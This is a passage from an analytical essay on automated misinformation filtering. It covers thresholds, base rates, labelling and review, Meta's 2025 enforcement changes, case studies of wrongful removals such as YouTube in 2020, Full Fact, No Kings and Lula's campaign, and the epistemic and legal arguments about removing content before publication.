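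A model calibrated on one mix of true and false posts also gives wrong probabilities on another. Researchers often train classifiers on collections where about half the items are false. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting the probability to a new base rate. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the post is false. In the training collection, the odds before reading a post were 1 to 1, but on a platform where 1% of posts are false, they are 1 to 99. The adjusted odds are therefore 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. To be 90% sure that a post is false, the platform would need a score of about 0.999.

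*FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a detector that sorts texts into six bands of risk. In the highest band, 88% of the 48 texts were false, which is slightly below the 90% threshold. However, about half of all the texts in the test were false. With the same adjustment for a platform with a base rate of 1%, only about 6% of the posts in that band would be false.

Elkan's formula assumes that false and accurate posts look the same as they did in training and only their proportions have changed. That is often untrue when a new story breaks. Verma separated the two problems for the word-weighting model, whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81 on unseen topics. Restoring the share of fake articles to its former level raised F1 to 0.94. So most of the fall came from the changed mix and a threshold that no longer suited it, but some came from the model being less able to tell fake articles from accurate ones.

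Calibration can also differ between groups of users, so a single threshold can treat them very unequally. According to Facebook documents leaked in 2020 and cited by Kayyali, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. A company that checked its scores only across the whole platform could easily miss such an error.

### Adding milder actions

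Besides deleting a post or leaving it alone, a platform can prioritise it for staff review or label it publicly. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), discussing tools that detect AI-generated images, states that "A threshold has meaning only through the action it triggers". A fairly unreliable detector may be good enough for choosing what staff look at first, but a public label needs stronger evidence.

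The cost rule can also cover a third action, labelling a post. Suppose that labelling an accurate post does 1 unit of harm, because it embarrasses the author and puts readers off, and that a labelled false post does 60% of its usual harm. The other values are unchanged. All of these numbers are illustrative.

| Action | Cost if accurate | Cost if false | Expected cost at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
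|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 0 | 1 | **0.50** | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Label | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | **0.68** | 0.62 |
| Delete | 9 | 0 | 4.50 | 1.80 | **0.45** |

The expected loss from labelling a post is (1 − p) + 0.6p, or 1 − 0.4p. Leaving the post alone has an expected loss of p, so labelling is better once p exceeds about 0.71. Deletion has an expected loss of 9 × (1 − p), which is the lowest of the three only when p is above about 0.93. Without labels, the platform would have deleted everything above 0.90, so the option to label is a reason to delete fewer posts.

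Holding a post for review fits into the same scheme. Yadav assigns review a fixed loss, whatever the post turns out to be, and assumes that the reviewer's decision is final. If that loss is 0.5, review is the best choice for every post between p = 0.5 and about p = 0.94, and the platform would never use labels, which are useful mainly because there are too few reviewers.

It is reasonable to assume that holding a post for review does a fixed amount of harm when the post is about the moon landing, since it loses little by waiting until tomorrow. But for a resident's video of water coming over a levee, a three-hour hold does nearly as much harm as deletion. A platform that holds all uncertain posts for review as a precaution will therefore do the most harm by delaying urgent ones.

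### What each action achieves

Deletion is the only one of these actions that ends a post's spread on the platform, so no experiment is needed to establish its direct effect. It is less clear whether deletion discourages people from posting misinformation again. In *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026) studied a decade of health misinformation on Twitter, during which the company introduced removals, reduced reach and then warning labels. Lasting changes in bot activity followed most of these measures, but the researchers found no significant deterrent effect on people. The study was observational, and other things about Twitter changed over those ten years.

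Holding posts for review works well if the model's confidence is lower on the decisions it gets wrong. Hu calculated the effect of having people decide the half of the items on which each model was least confident. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the remaining half would be 4.4%, compared with 13.6% on the whole collection. OLMo's would still be about 25%, because it was often confident when it was wrong. No large platform could have people review half of its uploads, so the gains in practice would be smaller.

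Low confidence is also a poor guide to which posts people would disagree about. The model Yadav examined was often very confident about sarcastic comments that divided the raters. Yadav got better results by asking it several narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, and looking for comments with many borderline answers. This identified disputed comments fairly well, but the model's ordinary confidence was still better for predicting which automatic decisions would be harmful. A platform filtering misinformation might want reviewers to see both satire that divides readers and posts where a mistake would do serious harm.

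Reducing a post's reach is gentler than deletion, since followers can usually still find the post, but it is the hardest action for an author to detect. Karami (2025), in *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation*, classes it as the least noticeable of the main approaches because it happens inside the ranking algorithm. Partnership on AI's *Fact-Checks, Info Hubs, and Shadow-Bans* notes that users may suspect it without being able to confirm it, so complaints are unlikely to reveal errors. The same review found very little structured evidence on how well interventions work, since platforms mostly publish totals such as the number of posts removed. Of the actions here, reduced reach has the widest gap between how much platforms rely on it and how much outsiders know about its effects.

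There is better evidence for labels. In a 2023 experiment that Glauser describes, Cameron Martel and a colleague showed true and false headlines to more than 14,000 people in the United States. Warning labels reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%.

These results suggest that the illustration above slightly overstated the benefit of labels by assuming that they prevent 40% of a false post's harm. If they prevent only 25%, labelling is the best choice between p = 0.80 and about p = 0.91, a much narrower range. The experiment put warnings only on false headlines, but a real filter would also label some accurate ones, and people would presumably believe and share those less too.

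Prompts avoid that problem if everyone sees them. Glauser also reports that Hause Lin and colleagues ran advertisements on Facebook and Twitter that encouraged people to consider accuracy before sharing. Among users who had shared misinformation before, the advertisements reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6% in the Facebook study of 33 million users and by up to 6.3% in the Twitter study of about 157,000. The Facebook study measured behaviour for only an hour after each advertisement, and the Twitter study for days or weeks.

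These effects are small, but a prompt takes only a few seconds of attention from someone whose post is accurate. A pre-publication filter could show a similar message to anyone about to publish a suspicious post and let them decide whether to go ahead. Lin's advertisements were not aimed at particular posts, so the studies cannot show how people would react to a prompt about their own post, which might feel like an accusation. For an honest mistake, such as an out-of-date polling place, a prompt could work better than anything else on this list, because the author can correct the post before anyone reads it.

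### Crowd-written notes and the people they correct

Community Notes, which X and Meta both use, differs from all of these because it relies on contributors rather than a filter to assess posts. On X, a note appears under a post when contributors who have usually disagreed in the past rate the note helpful. YouTube and TikTok are testing similar systems.

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on how notes affect the posts they correct. Once a note appears, people repost the misleading post much less, and its author is more likely to delete it. But most proposed notes never appear, and those that do often arrive after much of the spread has happened. Notes also need readers, so they cannot replace a filter that acts before publication, but they are a reason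 to let a doubtful post through and correct it afterwards.

Chuai and colleagues studied whether a correction also changes what the author does next. Their sample was 19,854 accounts on X that had written posts that received a note, similar posts whose proposed notes were never displayed, or both. They compared how posting changed in the two situations from the four weeks before a note appeared, or would have appeared, to the four weeks after. Corrected authors posted about as much as before, with an estimated change of −0.1% and a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way. Their misleading content increased by an estimated 3.8%, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

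The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading content before the correction posted 10.2% more in total afterward. They also seemed to post 8.3% more misleading content, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. A language model judged which posts were misleading, and the study could not include accounts that had since disappeared.

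This does not show that deletion is better. Chuai and colleagues cite studies in which deleting posts that broke the rules, or explaining why a post was removed, led to fewer later violations, but also one in which temporary bans led people to post more, and worse, content. Karami and colleagues found weak deterrence among people on Twitter, and an author who was right has no bad behaviour to correct. Together, these points suggest that platforms should choose an action mainly for its effect on the post in question.

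### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require a much higher confidence threshold before its filters removed anything. The filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and for lesser violations Meta would wait for a user to report the post. Zuckerberg described this as a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer posts by mistake.

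Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. It then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

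Fewer mistakes do not necessarily mean more careful decisions. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%. If a company halves both its removals and its mistakes, fewer users lose an accurate post, but its precision is unchanged, so a removed post is just as likely as before to have been acceptable. A 75% fall in mistakes is harder to explain by fewer removals alone, and Meta has since put its precision worldwide at about nine in ten.

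Meta also publishes prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to posts breaking a given rule. It said prevalence stayed much the same for most types of violation. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose in the first quarter from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The largest change was in violent and graphic content.

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
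|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first increase was small in absolute terms, but it raised views of violent content as a share of all views by roughly 40%. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta attributed a further rise directly to its changes to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps to limit the rise. The later figures are harder to compare with the early ones because, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), new training and procedures had affected how reviewers labelled the samples used to measure prevalence. Meta's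 *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) credit the fall at the end of the year to adjusted detection, which suggests that filter settings affect prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to world events.

SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, argues that the fall in mistakes results from less proactive enforcement and that even a slight rise in prevalence may hide a much larger increase in harm. The first point is largely right, and Zuckerberg had more or less said so. The second is less convincing if it assumes that narrower filtering lowers measured prevalence, because Meta estimates prevalence from labelled samples, not from what its filters catch. A stronger reason for caution is that Meta does all the measuring itself.

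The episode shows that a platform can cut wrongful removals quickly, with an increase in violations that is visible but, on Meta's figures, modest for most types. It is much weaker evidence about misinformation, because the increases Meta highlighted were in violence, bullying and nudity. Meta also announced the end of its American fact-checking programme at the same time, so the effects of the two decisions would be hard to separate.

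### Should the threshold be lower in an emergency?

The case for accepting more wrongful removals in an emergency follows from the rule that sets the threshold by comparing the harm of each error. On polling day, a false message about closing times can make people miss their chance to vote, and a correction the next morning won't help them. Karami and colleagues note that disaster rumours tend to peak during the crisis and fade soon afterwards, so a crowd-written note may arrive too late. If leaving a false post up becomes nine times as harmful as usual, and so as bad as deleting an accurate one, the threshold for deletion falls from 0.90 to 0.50. If the filter can also label posts instead of deleting them, the threshold falls from 0.93 to about 0.60.

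The base rate may also rise. If 10% of the posts about an event are false, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of about 91%, compared with 47.6% in the first example. YouTube accepted more wrongful removals for a time in 2020, during the pandemic.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) applies the idea to a simulated platform. The moderator normally removes posts with a harmfulness score of at least 0.7. It lowers this threshold when the overall level of harm on the platform exceeds a target, and raises it again when harm subsides. Real platforms can easily neglect to relax their rules again. Their heavier use of automation, for example, outlasted the emergency of 2020.

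The main objection is that an emergency makes both errors more harmful. The flood video is far more useful at 6 a.m. on the day of the flood than a week later, and deleting it could lead to deaths. If wrongful removals also become nine times as harmful, the threshold returns to 0.90.

The scores are also least reliable in the first hours of a crisis, when some models, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues, give definite verdicts on claims that nobody can yet settle. Lowering the threshold during those hours means acting on lower confidence scores when the scores are already too high. Prompts, labels marking a claim as unconfirmed, and a faster queue for human review do less damage than deletion when the software is wrong.

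The case is strongest for a specific claim that officials have already contradicted, such as the wrong closing time for polls, as long as the software can tell a post that repeats the claim from one that corrects it. For such a post, p can be high, and most of the harm occurs within a few hours. The case is weakest for an unconfirmed eyewitness report, because p is little more than a guess and a wrongful removal would most hurt the people closest to the danger.

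## Accurate content that was removed, and what it cost

When a filter blocks an accurate post before publication, usually only the author can notice. The well-documented wrongful removals involve filters for spam, violence or suspicious account activity rather than misinformation, and mostly affected authors with a large enough audience to publicize their complaints. These cases are still useful because notice, appeal and correction work in much the same way whatever rule the software applied.

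In 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government expert body, brought Facebook, YouTube and TikTok together with fact-checkers and academics. According to CDEI's *The role of AI in addressing misinformation on social media platforms*, the companies acknowledged that relying more on algorithms during the pandemic had caused substantially more content to be wrongly identified as misinformation. The admission was general, so individual cases have to come from other sources.

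### Facebook's spam filter, March 2020

On 17 March 2020, as much of the world was going into lockdown, Facebook's automated system for removing links to abusive websites began removing legitimate news stories about the coronavirus, along with posts on other subjects. It was an anti-spam system, not a misinformation filter. In place of the removed posts, users saw a notice that read "This post goes against our community standards on spam", as The Japan Times reported.

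Users complained publicly when Facebook marked legitimate coronavirus information as spam and removed it. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied on Twitter that a bug was responsible. By the next day Facebook had restored everything it had wrongly removed, according to Engadget's *Facebook bug marked legitimate coronavirus info as spam* (2020). The company was relying more on software at the time because of the pandemic, but Rosen said the bug was unrelated to changes in its moderation workforce.

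The error was probably corrected this quickly because it was so obvious. When a filter removes well-known news articles from many accounts at once, users compare their experiences and soon realize that they did nothing wrong. Someone who loses a single post to an ordinary false positive has no similar cases to compare it with.

### YouTube, April to June 2020

In the spring of 2020, with its review offices closed by the pandemic, YouTube chose to let its software remove many videos without human review, which led to wrongful removals. Normally, people reviewed the videos that the software flagged, and they cleared millions every quarter.

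The software enforced all of YouTube's rules, not just those on misinformation. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* lists 3.8 million removals for child safety, 3.2 million for spam and 1.7 million for nudity, together about three-quarters of the total. Some of the remaining removals may have been for misinformation.

The first three rows of this table come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the last two follow from them.

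| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals revealed the errors. Authors were hardly more likely to appeal than before, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed. The 161,000 reinstatements are a minimum count of wrongful removals, because most authors never appeal. Viewers could not have done much to identify the errors, since 42% of the removed videos had no views.

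YouTube had warned in March that appeals would take longer. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), it wrote that it had assigned extra resources to appeals, but it did not report how long uploaders waited. For most videos removed without human review, YouTube did not issue a strike, which is a mark against a channel that can lead to the channel's removal if repeated. It issued one only when it had very high confidence that the video broke its rules. The number of channels it removed stayed at roughly 2 million a quarter.

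### Full Fact on TikTok, spring 2026

In spring 2026, TikTok removed a video in which a fact-checker from the British organisation Full Fact gave practical advice on avoiding misinformation about the conflict in the Middle East. TikTok said its automated systems had identified a violation of its rule on violent and criminal behaviour, which forbids threats, the glorification of violence and the promotion of crimes. These systems were not filtering for misinformation. Full Fact suggests in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) that the software reacted to keywords or themes without taking the video's purpose into account.

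Full Fact learned of the removal from TikTok's violation notice. It appealed, and TikTok rejected the appeal without a meaningful explanation. TikTok lifted the strike only after Full Fact completed a quiz on the guidelines, but the video stayed down. Full Fact then published its account on 2 April. By 7 April TikTok had reinstated the video and attributed the removal to a moderation error.

The platform restored the video within five days of the complaint becoming public, after the ordinary appeal had failed. Publicity may not have been the cause, but an author without a website that journalists read would have had few other options.

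### No Kings, October 2026

On 17 October 2026, an automated Meta security system that detects bot-like accounts suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump. It was the day of a national protest meant to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. The system was not a misinformation filter, and it suspended a whole account rather than removing a post.

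The account disappeared at about 1.30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the events, so the organisers noticed immediately. The account was back after about 90 minutes, but the organisers could not post until after 5 p.m., according to Legum's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026). The coalition also passed on reports that other posts about the protests and early voting had been hard to reach on Meta's platforms. Those reports are harder to assess, because a restricted post and an unpopular one can look the same from outside the company.

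Just after 6 p.m., Meta's spokesman Andy Stone apologised and wrote that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger automated systems. The coalition answered that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone gave a different cause. Meta's network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags, and the volume had risen about fourfold in intense bursts. (The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) turns this into four times the speed of human browsing, which Stone did not write.)

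A first explanation given within hours can easily be wrong, and the second may reflect a closer look at the logs. But reading posts is different from publishing them, and nobody outside Meta can check which one triggered the suspension.

### Lula's campaign, October 2026

The Brazilian case involves several systems, and it is much less clear what each was meant to catch. Before the presidential runoff on 25 October 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta attributed the problems to technical faults, anti-fraud measures and compliance with regulations. None of the published explanations suggests that a misinformation filter was involved.

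Meta acknowledged that it had deactivated some of the campaign's advertisements by mistake, according to EconoTimes' *Brazil's Electoral Court Fines Meta $1.3 Million in Election Dispute* (2026). The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* obtained internal messages in which Meta employees accepted that glitches and algorithmic limitations had stopped Lula's accounts from paying to show certain posts to more people. Engineers insisted in the same messages that these were system failures.

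The campaign detected the problems itself and took them to Brazil's Superior Electoral Court on 10 October. Meta's account then grew more detailed:

- By 13 October it had acknowledged that "technical issues" had reduced the reach of Lula's content, as Ribeiro (2026), in *Meta admits "technical issues" hurt Lula online. His campaign sees bias*, reported.
- On 16 October it described two worldwide faults. One froze view counts on Instagram Reels in more than 100 countries, although Meta said that people were still being shown the videos as usual. The other disrupted a tool for turning Instagram posts into advertisements.
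- It also said that a loophole in its image generator had let people make pictures of Bolsonaro for a day longer than pictures of Lula.
- It put about 70% of the measures on Lula's accounts down to court orders, according to Morales (2026), in *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*.

All of this could be true, but Savarese (2026) points out in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* that Meta did not explain why its software had recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels, a practice the court had ruled illegal. Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors had differed by candidate, which counted against a purely technical explanation. But Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and complained of unfair treatment too.

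On 15 October, before the vote, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais a day. On 18 October Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had fully complied, or the daily fine would rise to 1 million reais, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE dá 24h para Meta comprovar igualdade na distribuição de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026). Meta responded with a list of 17 measures. One was a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, as Wallace reports. Meta can promise such a review to two campaigns far more easily than to billions of users.

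Lula won the runoff. On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million, for three days at the lower rate and six at the higher. According to ABC News' *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3M for failing to comply with court orders* (2026), the court cited delays, incomplete information and data that was difficult to verify. The justices found no evidence so far that Meta had tried to influence the result, and Bellizze wrote that such a finding would need compelling evidence of intent.

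Legum presents the two cases as part of a series of "errors" affecting critics of President Trump, along with Meta's disabling of Instagram accounts belonging to Albanian groups while they were protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. It is reasonable to suspect bias, since Meta has courted the president. But Meta's own estimate for December 2024 implies that it may have been making hundreds of thousands of mistaken removals a day. With that many errors, someone could compile a list of wronged critics, or wronged supporters, of almost any politician. Establishing bias would require error rates for both sides, which outsiders do not have.

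### The BMJ, where people decided

In a 2021 dispute, by contrast, people made the decision and the subject was misinformation. That November the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published a whistleblower's allegations of poor practice at three clinical trial sites run by Ventavia, a contractor on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. Lead Stories, a fact-checking company under contract to Facebook, gave the article a "Missing Context" label.

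Facebook did not usually limit the reach of posts with that label, but under a temporary policy it did so for posts about COVID-19 or vaccines. Readers told the *BMJ* that they couldn't share the article. Lead Stories had not rated the article false, but according to EFF, some readers saw a warning that people who repeatedly shared "false information" might have their posts removed from the News Feed.

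Unlike the authors in the automated cases, the *BMJ* received reasons it could dispute. Lead Stories objected that the headline and other passages overstated the problem and unfairly discredited the trial data. It also doubted the whistleblower because of past social media posts about vaccines, and considered that anti-vaccine campaigners were sharing the article widely. Those last two reasons resemble the predictions from accounts and communities described earlier, because people also judge a claim by who makes it and who repeats it.

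Having reasons did not get the *BMJ* a correction. It wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, but Lead Stories replied in his place and defended the label. Facebook's policy was that publishers should take such disputes directly to the fact-checkers. In the cases involving software, Facebook eventually admitted some kind of error. Nobody did here, because the two sides disagreed about what a fair summary of the evidence would be, and more accurate software would not settle that.

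### Lost speech, income and time

The most direct harm is that people cannot say what they wanted to say when it mattered. No Kings got its account back the same day, but it had lost about three and a half hours of posting during the protests. Even when a post is reinstated, the delay may matter a great deal for a call to vote early, though it hardly matters for a guide to repairing bicycles.

Some authors also lose money. A video earns no advertising revenue while it is down, and a small business whose advertisement is removed may lose a week's customers. Legum reports that Meta initially rejected advertisements for *Musk*, a critical documentary about Elon Musk, and then called the rejection an error. Authors' total losses are unknown, and YouTube gave no estimate when it reported on its 2020 removals.

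How much readers lose also depends on whether they can get the same information elsewhere. Most people who could not open a newspaper's coronavirus story on Facebook in March 2020 could still visit the newspaper's website. The timing made those removals alarming, but they probably kept few people from essential facts for long. The resident's video of the breached levee, however, has no substitute until the county confirms the breach three hours later. A wrongful removal does the most harm when the information is urgent and only one source has it, and that source is unlikely to be a famous publisher.

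### Deterred authors and penalised fact-checkers

After losing its appeal, Full Fact asked whether it was now "effectively barred from creating content about any conflict". An author who does not know what triggered a removal has to guess what to avoid, and the safest choice is to avoid the whole subject. Strikes add to this pressure because another mistake could bring penalties beyond the removal of a video.

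Nobody has measured this effect well, because it consists of posts that people decided not to write. The research on deterrence among people who post misinformation is mixed, as the findings of Karami, Chuai and their colleagues show. But if fear of removal stops some people from posting falsehoods, it presumably stops some honest people from posting too, so it would be inconsistent to count deterrence only as a benefit of deletion. Honest people may be easier to deter, because they are more likely to care about following the rules.

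Fact-checkers are especially likely to lose accurate posts, because a filter can delete a correction for repeating the rumour it corrects. Suppose that 1,000 posts give a false closing time for polls, 100 posts correct it, and the filter deletes 90% of each. Far fewer false posts remain, but readers who see one of the 100 left have only 10 corrections to find. Platforms such as TikTok also rely on fact-checkers to help their moderators learn which claims are false, so penalising fact-checkers weakens that source.

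A mistaken penalty can also damage a fact-checker's or journal's reputation. The warning Facebook showed *BMJ* readers implied that they were about to spread a falsehood, and some of them must have believed it.

### Who bears the errors

These harms fall unevenly across languages. Several participants in the CDEI forum worried that moderation worked less well outside rich countries, and some thought platforms' algorithms were less effective in non-Western languages. They also pointed out that many of these countries lack the impartial media and strong civil society organisations that would rebut misinformation. A classifier that works poorly in a language may delete more of its speakers' accurate posts and leave up more false ones.

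The participants gave their impressions, and the forum produced no error rates by language. The leaked Facebook figure on Arabic content is more concrete, but it concerns terrorism filters. The Brazilian dispute includes a small example from Portuguese, a language with plenty of written text. Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário" ("Flávio future prisoner") into "future president". Few Brazilian voters would have needed the translation, but a filter that translates posts into English before scoring them could reverse their meaning in the same way.

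Some people are also better able than others to get a wrongful removal corrected. Full Fact could publish a complaint, No Kings had a national audience, and a sitting president could go to court. The known cases are therefore a poor sample of wrongful removals. Someone who posts a flood warning in Quechua to 40 followers is more likely to have it wrongly removed, if the impressions from the forum are right, and less likely to get anyone to review the removal.

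### Does removal weaken the evidence that remains?

Filtering could also harm all of a platform's users, including those who never lose a post. Harris (2024), a philosopher at the University of Vienna, argues that when a third party controls which evidence people see, the evidence they do see becomes weaker.

The argument concerns questions that laypeople cannot settle for themselves, such as whether a substance protects against a new virus. Suppose most experts correctly say that it doesn't work and has serious side effects, while a few disagree. A layperson does well to side with the majority, whose view has probably survived more scrutiny, but the disagreement is a reason to be somewhat less confident. A platform may therefore seem to help by removing the dissenters' false claims.

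Harris objects that agreement among experts is evidence for a claim only because it would be unlikely to appear if the claim were false. If moderators can remove dissent, an apparent consensus could be the result of their removals. The reader then depends on the moderators as well as the experts, and moderators usually lack expertise in the subject. According to Harris, a realistic possibility that moderators would remove accurate content is enough to weaken the reader's grounds for belief, even if they have made no mistakes.

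A little probability theory helps to test this. A signal is evidence for a claim when it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Let the signal be that all the experts a reader can see agree. If the reader starts out thinking the claim as likely to be true as false, then

confidence after seeing agreement = P(agreement if true) / [P(agreement if true) + P(agreement if false)].

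The numbers in this table are invented and are not Harris's.

| What the reader believes about moderation | Chance of visible agreement if the claim is true | If it is false | Confidence after seeing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Moderators remove only false dissent | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Moderators often remove accurate dissent too | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| 75% chance of the careful kind, 25% of the careless kind | 95% | 20% | 83% |

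The second row is a problem for any claim that controlling evidence always weakens it. If moderators remove only false dissent, agreement becomes slightly better evidence. Harris allows for something like this, using the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's example of a parent who makes a child's beliefs more reliable by letting the child hear only accurate testimony.

The last row supports Harris's point about mere possibility. Even if the moderators are careful, a reader who thinks there is a 25% chance they are careless should be less confident than a reader of an unmoderated platform. The loss of confidence is modest and depends on how much the reader suspects. Wrongful removals increase that suspicion, and so do explanations that change overnight. In São Paulo, demonstrators gathered outside Meta's offices before the court had reached any finding about intent. Whatever Meta's motives were,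 its known errors gave people a reason to wonder about the posts they were and weren't seeing.

The argument is also strongest for scientific questions that readers can judge only by what experts appear to think. A voter who wants to know when polls close, by contrast, can check the county's website, and deleting a rumour from a platform does not make that website weaker evidence. As Harris points out, removing fakes can even strengthen the remaining evidence, because viewers have more reason to trust the videos left on a platform that reliably removes fabricated ones.

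The claim that removal makes people suspicious has less support. Harris cites research from 2023 in which people distrusted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 partly because they thought platforms were suppressing dissent. Those people had already been called conspiracy theorists, so they may have been unusually suspicious from the start. Harris replies that philosophers of science have also argued that consensus carries weight only if dissent is possible. That argument supports the reasoning behind the distrust but doesn't show how common the distrust is.

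Trusting moderation too much is also risky. In experiments where only some false headlines carried a warning label, people found the unlabelled false ones more credible than they would have with no warnings at all, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Harris expects removal to have the same effect, because people who believe that a platform deletes falsehoods may trust the ones it missed. This is plausible but still an extrapolation from labels.

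Harris doesn't conclude that platforms should stop removing misinformation. If they did, they would still remove hate speech and calls to violence, which would arouse some of the same suspicion, and people running bot networks would still manipulate what appears to be popular opinion. A pre-publication filter makes the problem harder for readers to deal with because they can't see that a post was blocked, whereas a visible label at least shows them where the platform has intervened.

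### The harm of leaving misinformation up

In 2020, YouTube defended its removals by saying that, with fewer reviewers, it could either limit enforcement to what they could handle and leave more harmful videos up, or remove more videos, including some acceptable ones. "Because responsibility is our top priority," the company wrote, "we chose the latter". It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, and removals in those areas more than tripled. YouTube acknowledged that the removed videos included dares, challenges and other innocently posted videos that it thought might endanger minors.

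Facebook's figures for the same period give some idea of the other option. Its removals of content involving child sexual abuse fell by almost half, and removals of suicide-related content on its platforms fell by 79%, according to a Protocol report cited by Tubefilter. Unless people posted far less of this material, much of it stayed up. Many people would probably accept the wrongful removal of 161,000 videos to avoid that.

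But this argument concerns child abuse and extremism, and does not automatically extend to misinformation. A missed video of abuse does severe and certain harm to an identifiable victim, whereas a false post about a vaccine may harm nobody or, if enough people believe it, contribute to deaths.

Misinformation can do serious harm. CDEI held that during the pandemic it had led people to use dangerous false cures, slowed the uptake of vaccines and contributed, directly or indirectly, to many deaths. Harris describes an unusually clear individual case, in which Edgar Maddison Welch fired shots in a Washington pizza restaurant days after watching YouTube videos claiming that politicians were running a child trafficking ring there. Removing those videos might well have prevented the shooting.

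It is harder to say how typical such cases are. Harris cites studies in which a small share of users consumed and shared most of the misinformation, and one in which contact with Russian trolls had no detectable effect on political behaviour. Small groups can still decide a close election or commit violence. Some banned users also move to less moderated sites and become more radical there, though Harris expects removal to reduce false beliefs overall.

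A filter that screens every upload exposes every author to the risk of a wrongful removal, while much of the misinformation comes from relatively few accounts. That favours narrow rules about specific dangerous claims, and closer attention to accounts with a record of breaking them, over a low threshold for removing anyone's posts. This approach wouldn't help with a dangerous rumour that starts with an unknown account.

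Platforms also partly control how much harm a wrongful removal does. In 2020 YouTube withheld most strikes and put more resources into appeals. Facebook, short of reviewers, switched off the option to request an official review and let users leave feedback instead, according to CDEI. If dropping strikes and correcting errors quickly made a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation, instead of nine times as in the earlier example, the right threshold would fall from 90% to 80%. A platform can therefore better justify removing more posts if it reduces the harm its mistakes do to the people affected, although this would achieve very little for urgent posts such as the levee video.

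## Legal limits on blocking speech before it is published

Lawyers call a restriction that stops speech before it reaches an audience a prior restraint. Governments began licensing books after printing was invented, and later licensed newspapers and films. Courts have also issued orders, called injunctions, that can forbid a publication. In *The digital prior restraint*, Vargas Penagos (2025) applies the law on prior restraint to upload filters, the usual legal name for pre-publication filters.

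### Why courts distrust bans before publication

If a newspaper reports that a minister took bribes and the minister sues, readers have already seen the article, the minister has to start the case, and the court can examine what harm the article did. If the government can ban the article in advance, the newspaper has to fight for permission while the story gets old, and the judge has to guess what harm it would do. Vargas Penagos takes these objections to advance bans from the older legal literature, where the last one is known as "adjudication in the abstract". Licensing adds a bias towards refusal, because an official may get into trouble for approving a harmful text but rarely for rejecting a harmless one.

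American law makes it nearly impossible to ban speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Three of the justices complained that they had less than a week to decide such difficult questions, whereas an upload filter makes millions of decisions, each within moments.

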